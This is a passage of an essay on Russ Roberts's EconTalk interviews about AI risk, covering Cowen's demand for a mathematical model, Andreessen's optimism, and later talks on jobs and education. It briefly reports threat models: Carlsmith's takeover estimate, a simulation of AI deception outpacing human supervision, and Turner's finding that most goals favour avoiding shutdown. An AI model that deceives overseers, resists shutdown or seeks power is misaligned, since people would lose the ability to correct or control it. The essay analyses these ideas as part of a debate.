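In mid-2023 one could reasonably wonder which of the two a chatbot resembled. It wrote fluently about everything but often failed at problems that took several steps of reasoning. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody could have looked those proofs up, so the comparison with a search engine no longer holds, whatever one thinks about the danger.

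Roberts also suggested testing creativity by asking whether a model could produce a metaphor that changes how one sees the world. This is much harder than writing a poem in the style of Dr. Seuss, and the test would be hard to administer. Roberts has written a book about Adam Smith, whose "invisible hand" is probably the best-known metaphor in economics. Smith used the phrase only once in *The Wealth of Nations*, and later readers made it famous, so a judge in 1776 might well have missed its importance.

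Changes since 2023 bear only a little on the test. *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that AI editing had become good enough for Mowshowitz, which it had not been at the time of an earlier visit. But better editing does not necessarily give anyone a new way of seeing things.

Roberts's own alarm came partly from an image, Hoel's campfire. A machine that could pass Roberts's test could presumably use imagery to affect other people as Hoel affected him. That is close to the danger of persuasion that Roberts remembered from the Bostrom interview. The test seems less relevant to other dangers, since a machine could design a virus without any gift for imagery.

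Some of Roberts's doubts survived both conversations. By the listener's account Yudkowsky had not convinced him, and there is no sign that Mowshowitz persuaded him that a text predictor would come to want things. Seven weeks after Yudkowsky's episode came out, Roberts was still asking what "smart" means and was not ready to say that a model had the kind of originality he cared about. He also still had no remedy that he both liked and believed in. These doubts don't amount to a belief that AI is safe, because someone can be unsure what intelligence is, and whether a machine could want anything, and still be uneasy about companies racing to build smarter machines.

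## How Roberts answered guests who were not worried, 2023 to 2026

Roberts also interviewed people who saw little reason to worry. One was Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, whom Roberts described to Hoel as not scared at all. In a 2017 essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI, Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. He also argued that thinking alone solves few problems, because even a brilliant machine has to wait for its experiments to finish.

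The first argument resembles Roberts's later question to Mowshowitz about what "smart" means. But a machine could be worse than a squirrel at finding acorns and still plan a war better than any general. The second argument is stronger, though slow experiments only give people more time. Kelly was calm, but Hoel still alarmed Roberts soon afterwards.

### Cowen asks for a model

On 15 May 2023, a week after the Yudkowsky interview, EconTalk released one with Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. According to the notes to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen thinks people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Cowen copied this summary onto his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) without correcting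 it, so it presumably represents him fairly.

For Cowen, a convincing case meant a mathematical one. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, quotes him telling Roberts that he had asked many well-informed people for a model of "how the world is supposed to end". He said people who fear climate change or COVID can point to models, which others can test against data even if they dislike them. The people who fear AI, he said, had not produced one in about twenty years of serious discussion. He said he was inviting them to "join the discourse of science", not dismissing their idea.

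A simple epidemic model is an example of what he was asking for. Suppose each infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity. Once more than two-thirds of people are immune, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak shrinks. A critic can argue that each person would infect only two others, or that people will stay at home when they hear about the outbreak, and case counts will help show who is right.

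A reader of the forum post suggested that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already done something like this. In 2021 Carlsmith broke the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps. The first is that people will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070, and the last is that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. He gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The product is about 5 per cent.

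The reader doubted that Cowen would like this, and was probably right. The arithmetic makes it easy to see where two people disagree, since raising the third figure, the difficulty of alignment, from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the answer. But the six figures are Carlsmith's judgements, and no data will correct them the way case counts correct an epidemic model. Another reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses when the machines' skill at deception exceeds people's ability to supervise them. He sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

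Cowen overstated his point when he said that not a single model existed. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved in 2021 that, in a broad class of simple decision problems, most goals favour keeping one's options open, which usually means staying switched on. Their proof is a mathematical model of one step in Bostrom's argument, whereas Cowen wanted a model of the whole route to catastrophe. It also assumes that machines are perfect optimisers, which no real system is.

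Few people took up the challenge. *a basic economics style model of ai existential risk* came from a blogger who later wrote that the worriers had basically ignored the challenge. The blogger had at first shared what seemed to be the common view, that a model adds little if the argument is simple enough to put in words, and that a modeller has so many free choices that the model could produce any result. One reader of the forum post went further and called modelling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from Friedrich Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, in which he warned economists against imitating physics where they could not measure what mattered.

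Roberts admires Hayek and has spent years warning other economists about false precision, so he is unlikely to insist on equations before worrying. A story about Neanderthals first alarmed him. He could consistently agree with Cowen that nobody has a good model and still be afraid, because the lack of a model is not evidence of safety. It is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's near-certainty, which Roberts had not accepted.

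### Freedom, the state and Marc Andreessen

Roberts partly shared Cowen's complaint about state power, which made it harder for him to dismiss. He had warned Hoel that some people use an existential threat to justify everything, though his own rule about avoiding ruin also seems to justify a great deal.

How much these two views conflict depends on why a person distrusts the state. A person may think that government control of AI would work but would sacrifice too much liberty and too many inventions. The rule about ruin then overrides the distrust, because people can recover from a bad law but not from extinction. Cowen's reminder that the risk is far from certain does little to change this, because the rule applies even when ruin is uncertain. If a person instead thinks governments would handle the danger badly or make it worse, the rule doesn't support state control, and the two views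 are mostly compatible.

Roberts's remarks to Hoel about a political system that responds poorly to such threats belong mostly to the second kind. History gives him some support, since a government built the atomic bomb, and a state that took charge of AI to protect the public might also want it for its army. The remaining option was for researchers to restrain themselves, which Roberts preferred but did not expect. His distrust of the state therefore did not reduce his worry, but it left him without the most obvious way to act on it.

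Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, went further than Cowen. According to the notes to EconTalk's *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), released on 10 July, he argued that AI will make everything better if people get out of the way, and that those who fear extinction are wildly overreacting. He had published a nearly 7,000-word essay on this in June. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation for his investment firm, covers the same argument, including his view that the free market should decide the future of AI.

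In the essay, Andreessen dismisses the idea of a machine takeover as a category error. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This is a confident version of the desires objection, and Bostrom's reply applies to it.

Andreessen's political argument suited Roberts better. It comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, whom Roberts had interviewed about it on EconTalk in 2007. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere campaigners for AI safety, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out smaller competitors.

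The theory is a good reason to read a proposed AI law closely and ask who helped write it. It doesn't show whether the danger is real, since Sunday drinking did as much harm whoever supported the ban. Andreessen also invests in AI companies, so anyone who discounts what the executives say about regulation should also discount his arguments against it. Roberts had already told Hoel that he found it odd to trust profit-seeking companies with AI. He usually trusts markets, and his reason for treating this one differently was presumably that a company ordinarily bears much of the cost of its mistakes, but no company could pay for the damage if its AI wiped out humanity.

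### Cowen again, February 2026

Cowen returned on 24 February 2026 to discuss a talk he had given at the University of Austin on AI in higher education. Roberts had a professional interest in the subject as president of Shalem College. The Hoover Institution (2026) published a transcript.

Roberts began by asking whether everyone would soon be unemployed and poor, with nothing left to do but comfort each other with a warm look. He was passing on the gloom he had seen on social media that month, but his own view was much calmer. He said he did not expect a world in which eleven people make fortunes and everybody else has cheap products and little to do, and that there would "for sure" be things for humans to do. He had said much the same to Hanson fifteen years earlier.

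Roberts worried about the speed of the change and about what work is for. He thought driverless cars might displace millions of taxi and truck drivers, and that the transition could be "politically very unpleasant" if it happened quickly. He was not against the cars and said he would never choose a human driver over one. Cowen replied that truckers also load cargo and deal with people along the way, and that he expected the change within ten years but not within two or three months.

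Cowen's general argument relied on Say's law, the principle that producing and selling goods generates the income to buy them. He said that if AI leads to more goods, it is hard to see how most people end up worse off. But Say's law doesn't determine who receives the income, so it is compatible with the eleven fortunes. Roberts made a different objection, which he called his only disagreement. By "better off", Cowen seemed to mean having more goods and services, and Roberts said people also care about work as a source of meaning. His one question was whether people would still have careers in which they could grow.

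Roberts later pressed the point again, saying he had no doubt there would be more "stuff". Cowen answered that growth also brings women's liberation and human rights, and he put the correlation between income per person and such gains at about 0.95. That is a very strong correlation, but it comes from countries that mostly grew rich through the work of their own people, who could strike or leave. Some Gulf states grew rich from oil and still allow their citizens few political rights. An economy that gets its wealth from machines might resemble those states more than Denmark, and the correlation would then be a poor guide.

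They also disagreed about government. Cowen said he would vote for a leading AI model over most current leaders, and that his biggest worry was that politics would get worse. Roberts did not think AI would be good at governing, because he saw governance as "almost inherently about trade-offs" and not something one optimises. An economist could object that optimising is a way of handling trade-offs, but a machine can do it only after somebody has decided how much each person's interests count, and political disputes are usually about that decision.

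### Wisdom and the seminar

Roberts was most sceptical about AI in education. First-year students at Shalem read Plato, Aristotle and Homer in groups of 25 or fewer and argue about what the texts mean. The closest thing in his own education was a study group of four graduate students who struggled over problem sets with no clear answers and no instructor. He did not think AI could help students absorb wisdom through the process itself, as such groups do. Some of his students have come back from war and read the *Iliad* alongside others who have also fought, and he thought fifteen weeks of conversation with a machine would not be the same.

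Cowen said Shalem should try it by letting each student take one class with AI, on Tudor England for example, with a human coach, and in a group if the subject needs one. He cited Adam Smith, who wanted teachers to compete for students, and said students would stop signing up if the class lacked warmth or depth. Roberts called the vision appealing and observed that a coach might cost less than someone with a doctorate in classics. He didn't say whether he would allow it, but asked how the coach would make the group's meetings anything like a class with a great teacher.

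Cowen's test would work better for Tudor history, where students can tell whether they are learning any, than for what Roberts says Shalem offers. He often says that people come there "not to study something, but to become something", and an eighteen-year-old who picks the easier class may never find out how the other one would have changed them. Roberts had written about such choices in *Wild Problems* (2022), a book on decisions, such as whether to marry or have children, that change the person who has to judge them.

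Roberts also worried about writing, because much of his ability to think, he said, comes from his ability to write. He spoke of students who overuse AI "perhaps to their own detriment", but was less sure where overuse begins. He asked Cowen which of these counted as cheating: having a model fix one awkward sentence, reorganise a draft, or write the whole essay. Cowen said he would teach students to write with and without AI, and would occasionally lock them in a room to see whether their unaided work matched what they handed in.

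Roberts does not use AI for his own writing, which he attributed to being old and set in his ways, but he loves using it for other things. When he reads the *Odyssey*, he has it list the characters with their main traits and the page where each first appears. To learn about a subject, he tells it to treat him as a novice, asks for three examples to check that he has understood, and asks again if he hasn't. He said that it never gets tired or bored, but he finds it "awfully obsequious".

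Roberts enjoyed using AI, but that did not reassure him about everyone else. He recalled a post in which the economist Noah Smith compared the pleasure of using AI to the early pleasure of social media, which Smith came to think was ruining the country. Roberts asked Cowen whether he was confident that people would be happy to live in the world they were entering. Cowen said that people on the whole do not love change, that the industrial revolution had also upset many people, and that AI would mostly prove too difficult or too costly to stop. Roberts said he thought that was true.

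Extinction never came up. Roberts could have raised it when Cowen named governance as his biggest worry, and he did ask whether Cowen meant in economics or overall, but the conversation stayed on politics. This is poor evidence that his fear from March 2023 had faded, since the two men had met to discuss universities. The worries Roberts did express to Cowen were about what people would do with their lives if humanity survived, whereas with Hoel he had discussed whether it would survive. His rule about ruin does not apply to these later worries in the same way, because a country can recover from a bad decade for truck drivers.

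Near the end Roberts said he remembered "very vividly" Cowen telling him, probably in their first conversation about AI, that Israel should have its own AI initiative. He had thought about it a lot over the previous two years. Cowen now said that a country in Israel's position would be "toast" without AI, and Roberts said that Israel had so much research under way that there was "nothing to worry about, at least in terms of effort". For a small country with enemies, falling behind in AI is also a danger, and a more familiar one than extinction. Unlike the risk of extinction, it gives every government that reasons this way a motive to build faster.
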